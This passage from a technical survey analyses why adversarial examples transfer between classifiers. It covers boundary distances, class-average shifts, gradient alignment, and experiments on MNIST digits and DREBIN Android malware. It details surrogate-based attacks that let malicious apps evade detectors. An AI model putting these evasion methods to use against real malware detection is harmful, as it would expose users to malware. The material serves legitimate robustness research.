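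Suppose the surrogate's boundary lies at a distance of 2 in the adversarial direction and the target's at 2.6, so the inter-boundary distance is 0.6. A perturbation of length 2.1 fools only the surrogate, while one of length 3 fools both. Whenever the inter-boundary distance is smaller than the surrogate's minimum distance, the target's boundary is less than twice as far away as the surrogate's. Doubling the smallest successful perturbation is therefore enough for transfer, unless the target's prediction changes back further along the line.

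Inter-boundary distance is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which model's boundary comes first. If the surrogate's boundary is at distance 1 and the target's is at 3, an example that barely fools the surrogate fails on the target. If the distances are swapped, such an example easily fools the target too, yet the inter-boundary distance is still 2. A large value therefore doesn't show that examples won't transfer, though a small value is good evidence that they will.

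### Logistic regression, an SVM and a network compared

Tramèr and colleagues compared a logistic regression, a linear SVM and a fully connected network, using each as both surrogate and target. They trained the models on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps to be classified as malware or harmless. DREBIN describes each app by about 500,000 yes-or-no features, of which they selected 1,000. They used equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, and their models were more than 94% accurate on this data.

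To find adversarial directions for the logistic regression and the network, they used a version of FGSM that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation and follows the gradient itself instead of its signs:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x L(x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x, y) \rVert_2}$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 5. For the SVM they used the 2016 attack, which steps against the weight vector of the correct class.

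On MNIST, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from a test digit in the legitimate direction, which points toward a digit of another class. The other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. Accuracy alone requires some agreement, because a model that labels both digits correctly must have a boundary between them. If the digits were 8 apart and each model placed its boundary at random between them, the boundaries would be about 2.7 apart on average. The measured gap is much smaller, although any sensible classifier would probably put its boundary near the middle.

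The adversarial direction is more informative, because two models can both be accurate without agreeing there. As expected, the boundary was closest in this direction and furthest in the random one. For most pairs of models and all three directions, the average inter-boundary distance was smaller than the average minimum distance. Between two networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the target's differed from it by 0.32. An attack of length 5 therefore went about three times as far as it needed to cross the surrogate's boundary, which left ample length to cross the target's too.

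The matched attacks in the 2016 matrix of five learners had about the same length, so many of those perturbations probably also went far past the surrogate's boundary. Perturbations that long can transfer even when the boundaries don't coincide. Two models whose boundaries were 2 apart along the line would still share most of these examples.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurement with a network trained on adversarial examples as the target. The inter-boundary distance rose from 0.32 to 0.63, which brought the total distance to the target's boundary to about 2.27, less than half of the attack's length. They concluded that this kind of training had barely moved the boundary and had mainly made the gradient less useful to a white-box attacker.

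The exception was the SVM, which as the surrogate gave much larger inter-boundary distances in the adversarial direction than the other two models did. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because they trained their SVM one-versus-rest, with a separate weight vector for each digit. The attack moves an image of class $k$ along $-w_k$, but the shortest route to another class $l$ runs along $w_l - w_k$. If the attack's direction is an inefficient way to cross even the SVM's own boundary, there is little reason to expect other models' boundaries to lie at the same distance along it. The gap would then be due more to the attack than to a difference between linear models and networks, since logistic regression is also linear and didn't show it.

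The results for DREBIN and for L1 distances followed the same pattern. On DREBIN, however, the lines pass through points that don't correspond to any real app, because an app either has a feature or doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues left the values unrounded because rounding would have made the distances too coarse. The DREBIN results therefore show that the models' boundaries are similar as mathematical functions, but a real app that crosses one boundary might not cross another.

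These distances are all averages over the test set, so they don't show how often the boundaries lie far apart for individual inputs. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports that most work still analysed the boundary of a single model and that few studies examined how the boundaries of different models relate.

### How many directions transfer

If many different perturbations of an input fool the surrogate, a target is more likely to share some of them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for as many mutually perpendicular adversarial directions as possible for each input. Suppose that fooling the model requires raising its loss by $\gamma$ with a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$. If the loss is roughly linear with gradient $g$, the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient must be at least

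$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2}$$

If directions are perpendicular to each other, the squared cosines of their angles with any one vector add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ directions can meet this condition. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this many always exist if there are enough input features. Doubling the perturbation budget quadruples the number of directions.

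For two fully connected networks on MNIST, a search using perturbations of length up to 5 found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. But random mixtures of the directions found, also of length 5, fooled the convolutional surrogate 80% of the time and its target 63% of the time, so the count of 2 understates how much of the adversarial region the two networks share.

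On DREBIN, where a perturbation could change at most ten features, an average of 42 separate perturbations fooled one network, and 22 of them also fooled the other. Changing ten random features didn't raise the error rate, so the errors depended on which features were changed.

These counts cover only pairs of networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) studied single networks, adding one dimension at a time to the space of perturbations. It found that the boundary gets further away with each added dimension, with most of the increase coming from the first few. An attacker limited to small perturbations would therefore have far fewer directions available than the MNIST counts suggest.

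### Moving digits towards the other class's average

Some perturbations fool many models without a surrogate. The idea comes from a limit on how robust a linear classifier can be, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived from the averages of the two classes. If both classes are equally common, the average distance $\rho$ from an input to a linear classifier's boundary satisfies

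$$\rho \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \rVert_2 + 4MR$$

where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the class averages, $R$ is the classifier's error rate and $M$ is the greatest length an input can have. A linear classifier that makes no mistakes can't be more robust than half the distance between the two averages, regardless of how it was trained.

The averages of two classes are often close together because images within each class vary so much. Fawzi and colleagues took MNIST 4s and 5s, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. Half the distance between the averages was 0.14, while the nearest image of the other digit was on average 0.72 away. A linear SVM changed its answer after an average perturbation of 0.08. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the three figures were 0.06, 0.39 and 0.04. Quadratic classifiers, which weight products of pixels, have a looser limit on robustness that depends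 on the averages of those products.

Tramèr and colleagues turned the difference between the averages into an attack. For an input with label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, they moved it by

$$r = -\varepsilon\, y\, \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}, \qquad \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

Each 3 moves in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and each 7 moves in the opposite direction. When $\varepsilon$ equals $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, the shifted 3s and the shifted 7s have the same average, so a linear model gives both classes the same average score.

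To find out when the shift also fools more complicated models, they wrote each model as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, a linear classifier on features $\phi(x)$. For a network, $\phi$ is every layer except the last. For a quadratic model on 784 pixels, it is the roughly 308,000 products of pairs of pixels. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages of these features, and let $\Delta$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. The shift changes the features by

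$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\, \delta_\phi + \beta\, \delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

Here $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ is perpendicular to $\delta_\phi$ and has the same length, and $\alpha$ is unrelated to the cosine in the count of directions. The shift works well if $\alpha$ is large and $\beta$ is small, so that moving the pixels towards the other class's average also moves the features towards their average for that class. Tramèr and colleagues call this pseudo-linearity.

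The size that $\alpha$ needs to have follows from the model's average score. For a model that makes no errors, with equally common classes, the average size of the score is $w \cdot \delta_\phi$. The part of the shift along $\delta_\phi$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w \cdot \delta_\phi$, so it cancels the average score when $-y\alpha = 1$. The perpendicular part may push the score the wrong way, and then $\alpha$ must be larger to compensate. This gives the theorem. If $\Delta$ is much larger than the model's error rate and

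$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \ge 1 + \frac{1 - \Delta}{\Delta}\, \mathbb{E}(|\beta|)$$

then the shifted inputs fool the model with a probability above zero.

The guarantee is weak because the condition concerns averages. If the average score falls by at least its average size, some input must cross the boundary, but the theorem doesn't establish how many do. For a linear model, the features are the pixels, $\beta$ is zero, and the condition reduces to $\varepsilon \ge \lVert \delta \rVert_2$.

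The printed condition also needs a correction. The proof assumes that the cosine between $w$ and a direction perpendicular to $\delta_\phi$ is at most $1 - \Delta$, but it can be as high as $\sqrt{1 - \Delta^2}$. At $\Delta = 0.51$, the value for the quadratic model below, the correction raises the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}(|\beta|)$ from 0.96 to 1.69. Tramèr and colleagues report which models met the printed condition but not the models' values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it's unclear whether the quadratic model and the fully connected network would meet the corrected condition.

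The experiment on telling 3s from 7s doesn't depend on the proof. It changed every test image by a Euclidean distance of 4, and people could still read the digits easily, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Cosine Δ | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
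| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so the linear model and the fully connected network did worse than chance, and the quadratic model did about as well as chance. The same shift fooled all of them, and computing it required only the class averages. Tramèr and colleagues didn't run a noise control, but random damage probably doesn't explain the errors. In the 2013 experiments, noise about twice as long as this shift caused at most 5% errors on two small networks that classified all ten digits.

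The convolutional network kept most of its accuracy even though its final weights were the most closely aligned with the difference between the class averages. Its convolutional layers didn't map the pixel shift to the same direction in the features, so the theorem's condition didn't hold. The network still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits, compared with 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

Tramèr and colleagues found that linear and quadratic models could accurately tell 3s from 7s only if their weights pointed roughly along the difference in class averages. Combining this with the theorem, they concluded that any accurate linear classifier and any accurate quadratic classifier for this task will share adversarial examples. The finding is an observation about one pair of digits, and the theorem relies on the condition that needs correcting, so the conclusion is well supported for the models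 they trained but not fully proved.

On MNIST with all ten digits, moving every pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between two class averages cut accuracy to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. This matters for interpreting surrogate experiments at the same budget, such as the attacks on Amazon's and Google's services. Some of the transfer measured between linear models and networks may come from this difference in averages, which any model trained on the digits is likely to pick up.

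On DREBIN, the shift followed by rounding changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average. It reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the fully connected network. An average of many malicious apps isn't a working program, so the result doesn't depend on the average looking like a typical member of its class, as an average image of a 3 does.

### Two pixels whose product gives the class

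Tramèr and colleagues then tested a stronger hypothesis suggested by these results, that adversarial examples made on one model will fool another if both models have low error on the same task and are easy to fool. If this were always true, nobody could block transfer attacks on a model without also making it robust to white-box attacks.

They began with a linear and a quadratic model that classified 3s and 7s, each with more than 98% accuracy. Adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between them at a rate above 60%, counting only images that both models had classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate after it. They then altered two pixels near the centre of every image and allowed pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, so their product was positive for 7s and negative for 3s.

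A linear model can't use this pattern, because its score contains the two pixels only as $u\,x_p + v\,x_q$. This sum has opposite signs for a 7 with both pixels positive and a 7 with both negative, so it averages zero over the 7s. The same happens with the two kinds of 3. Since the average is zero for both digits, the linear model learns to ignore the two pixels and classifies by the shape of the digit. A quadratic model has a weight for the product $x_p x_q$, which predicts the class perfectly, so the model learns to rely on that product.

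Both models remained easy to fool. A gradient attack on the linear model changes the strokes of the digit and hardly touches the two pixels, because their weights are close to zero. The quadratic model's prediction therefore stays the same. The attack on the quadratic model reverses the sign of the two pixels' product, which the linear model does not use. Tramèr and colleagues describe this attack as flipping the sign of both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged, so only one can have changed sign. They report that neither attack transferred to the other model, but give no rates. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

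The shift along the class averages would fail against the quadratic model for a related reason. If the two signs are equally common, each pixel averages zero in both classes, so the shift changes neither pixel. The average product of the two pixels does differ between the classes, which creates a large difference in the model's features, but the shift leaves that product unchanged.

The counterexample proves that two accurate models with the same inputs and training data can each be easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples. It fits the argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that transfer arises when models learn similar brittle features, since these two models learned different ones. In the class-average results, the data instead lead different kinds of model to a shared weakness. Neither result shows how often real datasets behave in either way,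 and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset contains a pattern like the one they added.

### An earlier example with four pixels

Fawzi and colleagues had already described a task on which a linear and a quadratic classifier rely on different properties of an image. The images have four pixels arranged in a square. Images in one class contain a vertical line and are slightly brighter overall, by an amount $a$ per pixel. Images in the other class contain a horizontal line and are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can separate the classes only by total brightness. Numbering the pixels down the left column and then down the right, Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic classifier that detects the line's orientation, and its formula factors as

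$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$$

The paper didn't consider transfer, but its formulas imply that the smallest perturbations don't transfer in either direction. The smallest perturbation that fools the linear classifier makes all four pixels darker or brighter by slightly more than $a$, with a length of about $2a$. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change either difference in the quadratic formula, so this perturbation doesn't fool the quadratic classifier, however large it is. The smallest perturbation that fools the quadratic classifier on a vertical line moves half a unit of brightness from one pixel to the diagonally opposite one, with a length of about 0.71. The total brightness stays the same, so the linear classifier's answer doesn't change.

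Transfer therefore fails in both directions, but this example doesn't refute the hypothesis about vulnerable models, because the quadratic classifier is robust. An attacker has to partly destroy the line to fool it. In the 2017 dataset, two extra pixels give a quadratic model something small to depend on, so both models are vulnerable.

### Partial splits in natural data

Researchers have found weak transfer on ordinary photographs, mostly between different kinds of deep network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. FGSM examples made on convolutional networks rarely fooled the transformers, while those made on transformers transferred better to convolutional networks. The study attributes this to the transformers' weaker reliance on fine,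 high-frequency patterns, which tend to be specific to the model that produced them.

This gap may come partly from the attack. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) ignored the gradients of the transformers' attention units and changed only some of the patches at each step, to avoid overfitting the perturbation to the surrogate. Its examples transferred much better to other transformers and to convolutional networks, and the study concluded that the two kinds of network are less different than one might suspect. In the two-pixel dataset, however, a better attack on the linear model would not improve transfer, because no direction that affects that model's output affects the product.

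*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained under different paradigms, such as ordinary training with labels and self-supervised training on unlabelled images. The features that these networks learn are still useful for ordinary classification across paradigms. As in the two-pixel case, the models succeed on the same task but have different weaknesses, though here all the models are networks.

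The closest natural example of failed transfer between linear models and networks is on MNIST, where adversarial examples transfer mainly in one direction. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* reports that examples made on linear SVMs were hardly better than noise at fooling networks. Examples made on networks fooled the SVMs much more often than noise did, though less often than examples made on other SVMs. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect such an asymmetry.

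The theory starts with a direction that fools every linear classifier that separates a given training set without error. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the SVM with the widest possible margin. It is a weighted sum of the training examples, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, in which no $\alpha_i$ is negative and the sum of $\alpha_i y_i$ is zero. For any other separating classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$,

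$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$$

because every $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ is positive when the classifier is right about all the examples. Moving an input far enough along $w^*$, or against it, depending on its class, therefore changes the answer of every such classifier. The direction depends only on the training data, like the difference between class averages.

Among networks, the proof covers only those with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and no negative weights in the last layer. The set of inputs that such a network assigns to the negative class is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A line from a negative training example to a positive one must leave this set. Because the set is convex, moving any other negative input far enough in the same direction also takes it out. Each side of a linear boundary is convex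 too, so moving inputs this way also fools linear classifiers.

Adversarial examples that fool a linear model can fail to fool a network. Take the three training points from the study's own example, with $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ in the positive class and $(0, -1)$ in the negative class. The maximum-margin SVM has $w^* = (0, 1)$, so it depends only on the second coordinate. A network that computes $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5) + \max(0, -x_1 - 0.5)$ and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero also classifies all three points correctly, but it depends only on the first coordinate. Moving the negative point upwards fools the SVM but never the network. Moving it along $(1, 2)$, towards a positive point, fools both.

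These proofs don't limit how far an input may move, so they show which directions two models share but not whether a small perturbation in those directions succeeds. The networks in the MNIST experiment were also deeper than the ones in the theory. The linear models were all SVMs, trained with a scikit-learn method that by default separates each digit from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this kind of training made their own SVM a poor surrogate, and their logistic regression didn't have the same problem. Repeating the experiment with 50 logistic regressions in place of the SVMs would show whether the weak transfer comes from linearity or from how the SVMs learn their weights.

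## Gradient size and gradient alignment as predictors of transfer

Predicting asymmetries such as the one between linear SVMs and networks on MNIST requires measures that describe the two models before any attack. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) derived two such measures from the models' loss gradients and added a third that describes only the surrogate.

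### The loss increase on the target

Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at some input, and $g$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same input. A small change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta \cdot g$. The attacker doesn't know $g$, so the best available choice is the $\delta$ that raises the surrogate's loss most. Under a limit $\varepsilon$ on Euclidean length, that is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$. The target's loss then rises by

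$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2} = \varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert_2 \cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert_2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is the increase from a white-box attack, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. Gradient size, $\lVert g \rVert_2$, is a property of the target alone. Gradient alignment, $\cos\theta$, is a property of the pair.

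Take a budget of 0.2 and a surrogate with gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. The perturbation is (0.12, 0.16), and its effect depends on the target:

| Target's gradient | Cosine | Loss increase from the transferred example | Loss increase from a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 1.92 | 2.0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so it can't explain why transfer works better in one direction, but gradient size can. If the model with gradient (8, 6) is the surrogate and the model with gradient (3, 4) is the target, the loss increase is 0.96, half of the 1.92 in the table. The target's margin also matters. Demontis and colleagues use a loss equal to minus the score for the correct class, so a loss increase of 0.96 overturns a prediction with a score of 0.5 but not one with a score of 1.5. Curvature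 may also cause asymmetry, because the formula assumes the target's loss is linear over the whole step.

The symmetry is exact only for a Euclidean budget and doesn't hold for FGSM, which keeps only the signs of $\hat g$. With the perpendicular gradients in the last row, an FGSM perturbation computed from (3, 4) raises the other model's loss by 0.2, while one computed from (4, −3) lowers the first model's loss by 0.2.

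For a linear target, a transferred perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as a white-box attack of length $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. It succeeds if $\varepsilon\cos\theta$ exceeds the input's distance to the target's boundary.

Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient size across learning algorithms, because a linear SVM with larger gradients than a network isn't necessarily easier to fool. One reason is that multiplying an SVM's weights and bias by ten makes its gradient ten times as long without changing how it classifies any input. In their digit experiment, the logistic regression with the weaker penalty had the largest gradients, but an SVM and a ridge classifier made more errors under white-box attack. The cosine between gradients ignores scale, so it can be compared across different kinds of surrogate.

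The third measure is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given attack point when the training set changes:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell(y, x, \hat w)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell(y, x, \hat w)\right]^2$$

Here $\hat w$ stands for the surrogate's parameters, and the average runs over training sets $D$ drawn from the same source. Suppose four surrogates of one kind, each trained on a different sample, have losses of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 at the same point, while four of another kind have losses of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Both groups have an average loss of 1, but their variances are 0.02 and 1. An attack on a surrogate of the second kind may climb a peak in the loss that exists only because of that model's training sample. An attacker can estimate the variance without access to the target, but the warning about comparing learning algorithms also applies to this measure.

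### Five learning algorithms on 8s and 9s

Demontis and colleagues took the 8s and 9s from MNIST and trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others. They trained the surrogates on the true labels rather than the target's predictions. They attacked 1,000 test images and repeated the procedure on ten random splits.

The surrogates were linear SVMs, logistic regressions, SVMs with an RBF kernel, networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and ridge classifiers, which fit $w \cdot x + b$ to the labels +1 and −1 by least squares. Each had a high-complexity version, with little or no penalty on large weights, and a low-complexity version, with a stronger penalty. Random forests of 30 trees, with and without a depth limit, were used only as targets. The attack took up to 1,000 steps to maximize the surrogate's loss within the perturbation budget, whereas the 2013 attack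 of Szegedy and colleagues minimized the size of the change needed to cause a misclassification.

The table gives the share of test images that each target misclassified at a Euclidean budget of 2. It counts all errors, including the 1% to 3% that the targets made on unaltered images. The last column averages over all twelve targets, though the table lists only five.

| Surrogate | Logistic regression, weak penalty | Logistic regression, strong penalty | Network, no penalty | Network, penalty | Forest, no depth limit | Mean of 12 targets |
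|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | 25% | 23% | 12% | 12% | 49% | 22% |
| Linear SVM, strong | 82% | 81% | 68% | 59% | 56% | 69% |
| Logistic regression, weak | 40% | 37% | 19% | 18% | 50% | 31% |
| Logistic regression, strong | 66% | 64% | 43% | 35% | 53% | 51% |
| Ridge, weak | 21% | 15% | 8% | 8% | 47% | 21% |
| Ridge, strong | 51% | 47% | 26% | 23% | 51% | 43% |
| RBF SVM, weak | 65% | 65% | 56% | 48% | 55% | 57% |
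| RBF SVM, strong | 77% | 77% | 69% | 60% | 57% | 68% |
| Network, no penalty | 67% | 66% | 60% | 46% | 54% | 56% |
| Network, penalty | 77% | 77% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 66% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 98% | 90% | 73% | none | |

The version with the stronger penalty was the better surrogate for all five learning algorithms. The 2013 experiments couldn't show this cleanly because their more heavily penalised linear models also produced larger perturbations. Here every surrogate had the same budget, so the advantage must come from the direction of the perturbations.

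Examples from the strongly penalised linear SVM fooled one network 68% of the time and the other 59%, compared with 67% and 58% for examples from another network. With the weak penalty, the same kind of SVM fooled the networks only 12% of the time. The strength of the penalty may also explain why examples from 50 linear SVMs did little more than noise to networks in the other experiment, although that experiment also used all ten digits and different networks.

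Stronger penalties also made the targets harder to attack. At a budget of 1, a white-box attack produced error rates of 96% on the weakly penalised linear SVM and 19% on the strongly penalised one. The rates were 89% and 60% for logistic regression, and 31% and 21% for networks. In every case, Demontis and colleagues found smaller input gradients in the strongly penalised version, as the formula implies.

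### The same cosine in both directions

Transfer between the two linear SVMs was much stronger in one direction than in the other, although their gradients were about equally aligned in both. The cosine between the gradients was 0.32 with the strongly penalised SVM as surrogate and 0.35 with the roles reversed, differing slightly because each role had its own training images. At a budget of 1, examples from the strongly penalised SVM fooled the weakly penalised one on 28% of images, against 5% in the other direction. Dividing each rate by the target's white-box error gives 0.29 and 0.26, so the gap comes almost entirely from how easy each target is to fool.

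The same result holds between a logistic regression and a network. The alignment between the strongly penalised logistic regression and the unpenalised network was 0.51 in both directions. At a budget of 1, the network's examples caused 15% errors on the logistic regression, and the logistic regression's examples caused 8% on the network. Dividing each rate by the target's white-box error rate gives 0.25 and 0.26. Most asymmetries between deep and classical models in this experiment therefore arose because the linear targets had boundaries closer to the data.

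The ratios don't stay equal as the budget grows. At a budget of 2, adversarial examples made on the strongly penalised SVM fooled the weakly penalised one on 80% of images, against 11% in the other direction. The effective white-box budget, $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, was about 0.64 against the weakly penalised SVM, which is enough to cross its boundary for most digits, and about 0.70 against the strongly penalised SVM, which is enough for only a few.

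Demontis and colleagues tested the alignment measure over all pairs of the ten models that have gradients, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the transferred perturbation and the white-box one. This is nearly true by construction, because on a linear model the attack follows the gradient. The more informative test compares alignment with the ratio of the target's error under transfer to its white-box error. At a budget of 1, that correlation was 0.91, so alignment accounts for about 83% of the variation in this ratio between pairs. The reported p-values are below $10^{-10}$, but they overstate the evidence because the 100 pairs reuse the same ten models.

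### Why a stronger penalty makes a better surrogate

Demontis and colleagues attribute the advantage of penalised surrogates to smoother and more stable loss functions. Their alignment figures show this stability. The gradients of two strongly penalised linear SVMs trained on different images had a cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with only 0.14 for two weakly penalised ones, even though both of these classified about 97% of ordinary digits correctly. A weakly penalised SVM was better aligned with a strongly penalised SVM than with another weakly penalised one.

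Both kinds of SVM generalised, but only the strongly penalised one learned about the same weights each time. This qualifies Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that a linear classifier learns about the same weights from any large sample because it generalises.

A simple decomposition of the gradient accounts for most of these cosines. Suppose that every gradient is the sum of a part common to all models of the task and a part that depends on the training sample, and that the sample-specific parts are perpendicular to the common part and to each other. If the common part makes up a fraction $r$ of the gradient's squared length, two separately trained copies of one model have a cosine of $r$, and models with fractions $r_1$ and $r_2$ have a cosine of $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. For the two SVMs, the predicted cosine is $\sqrt{0.14 \times 0.88} = 0.35$, about what Demontis and colleagues measured. For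 the strongly penalised SVM and the penalised network, whose copies had a cosine of 0.80 with each other, it is 0.84, against a measured 0.79 to 0.81. The predictions are less accurate for ridge classifiers. For the weakly penalised one and the penalised network, the predicted cosine is 0.38, but the measured value is 0.24.

On this reading, a strong penalty removes the sample-specific part and leaves what most models of the task have in common. For a linear model, this common part is probably similar to the difference between the class averages, which barely changes from one sample of digits to the next. Tanay and Griffin described heavily penalised linear models as approaching a classifier based on this difference, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that moving digits along it fools several kinds of model.

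The surrogates needed little data. With a fifth of the images, about 1,180, the strongly penalised SVM still averaged 64% at a budget of 2, and the weakly penalised SVM improved from 22% to 41%. This is probably because an SVM's training objective adds a penalty of fixed weight to the summed errors on all examples, so the penalty has more influence when there are fewer examples.

### Malware, where two linear models disagree

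Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on DREBIN's Android apps, keeping 5,000 of the features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any. The evasion rate is the share of 1,000 malicious apps that the target let through when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless apps. Before the attack, the targets missed 5% to 13% of the malicious apps.

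Stronger penalties again improved transfer. With 30 added features, the average evasion rate over all targets rose from 43% to 62% for the linear SVM surrogate and from 53% to 64% for logistic regression, but only from 58% to 62% for the network. The correlation between alignment and the error ratio, measured at five added features, was 0.69, compared with 0.91 on the digits, so alignment accounts for about half of the variation on this dataset. One reason may be that under an L1 budget, the attacker changes only the few features with the largest gradient entries, so most of the entries that the cosine compares don't affect the attack.

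Ridge classifiers behaved differently from the other models. A weakly penalised ridge classifier and a penalised network were both easy to fool directly, with white-box evasion rates of 100% and 97%, but their gradient alignment was only 0.05 in one direction and 0.03 in the other. Examples made on the ridge classifier evaded the network 11% of the time, the same rate as unaltered malware. Examples made on the network evaded the ridge classifier 13% of the time, against 8% for unaltered malware. By contrast, examples made on a strongly penalised logistic regression evaded the same network 82% of the time.

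Sampling noise can't explain this gap. Two copies of the ridge classifier had a cosine of 0.53 and two copies of the network 0.80, so if the two models shared one common direction, the cosine between them should have been about 0.65. Each must have learned something stable that the other did not. The training loss may be the reason, since least squares penalises an app for scoring too far on the correct side, and the losses of the SVM and logistic regression don't.

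This pair comes close to a natural case of two fairly accurate, vulnerable models with almost no transfer between them, which Tramèr and colleagues left open when they built their two-pixel dataset. The evidence covers only perturbations that add a few features, and the ridge classifier with its stronger penalty also did somewhat better against the same network, at 22%. Still, the case shows that two linear models of one task can differ more from each other than logistic regression differs from a network.

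### Forests and nearest neighbours

A forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the formula gives a loss increase of zero and the cosine is undefined. Yet on the digits, with a budget of 1, attacks from every surrogate made the forests misclassify 43% to 54% of the images.

Demontis and colleagues found a decision-tree node that labelled an image an 8 if one pixel was brighter than 0.002 and a 9 otherwise. The attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Training places thresholds at values that occur in the data, so if a pixel is nearly always black in one class, its threshold is very close to black. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 0.036, which is enough to cross such a threshold.

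The weakly penalised ridge classifier can serve as the noise control that the experiment lacks, because its direction had little effect on the networks. At a budget of 2, its examples produced an error rate of 8% on the networks but 47% on the forest without a depth limit. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, so the forests may have assigned nearly all altered digits to one class. At a budget of 5, the forests' error rates ranged from 51% to 78% depending on the surrogate. A constant answer can't produce rates well above half, so direction does affect the forests' errors at that budget.

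On DREBIN the forests were the most resistant targets, with evasion rates between 2% and 15% even after the attack added 30 features. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the L1 budget, since changing a few features is unlikely to affect every tree. A forest's vulnerability therefore depends on how the attack spreads its changes, which gradient size and alignment do not describe.

One way around the problem is to approximate the forest with a model that has a gradient. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detection, targets a forest of 200 trees and uses a small network trained on the forest's labels as the surrogate. A researcher could measure how well other surrogates' gradients align with this network's, but the result would not necessarily apply to the forest, because the network may not reproduce thresholds like the one at 0.002.

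The experiment did not include a nearest-neighbour classifier. The natural replacement for gradient alignment in that classifier would be the cosine between the perturbation and the direction from the nearest training example of the correct class to the nearest one of a wrong class. This line of work has not tested whether that cosine predicts transfer from networks.

### Later tests on deep networks

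Later studies have tested these predictors almost entirely on deep networks. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) examined the claim that adversarial examples transfer better from smoother surrogates. They defined smoothness by how fast the loss gradient changes as the input moves, and trained surrogate networks in ways that affect it. The table gives transfer rates against one target, VGG-16, for perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel. The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

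| How the surrogate was trained | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Label smoothing (slightly uncertain training labels) | 44.8% | 13.2% |
| Penalty on the length of the input gradient | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (low loss even when the weights shift slightly) | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation with a penalty on the gradients of the class scores | 96.6% | 76.6% |

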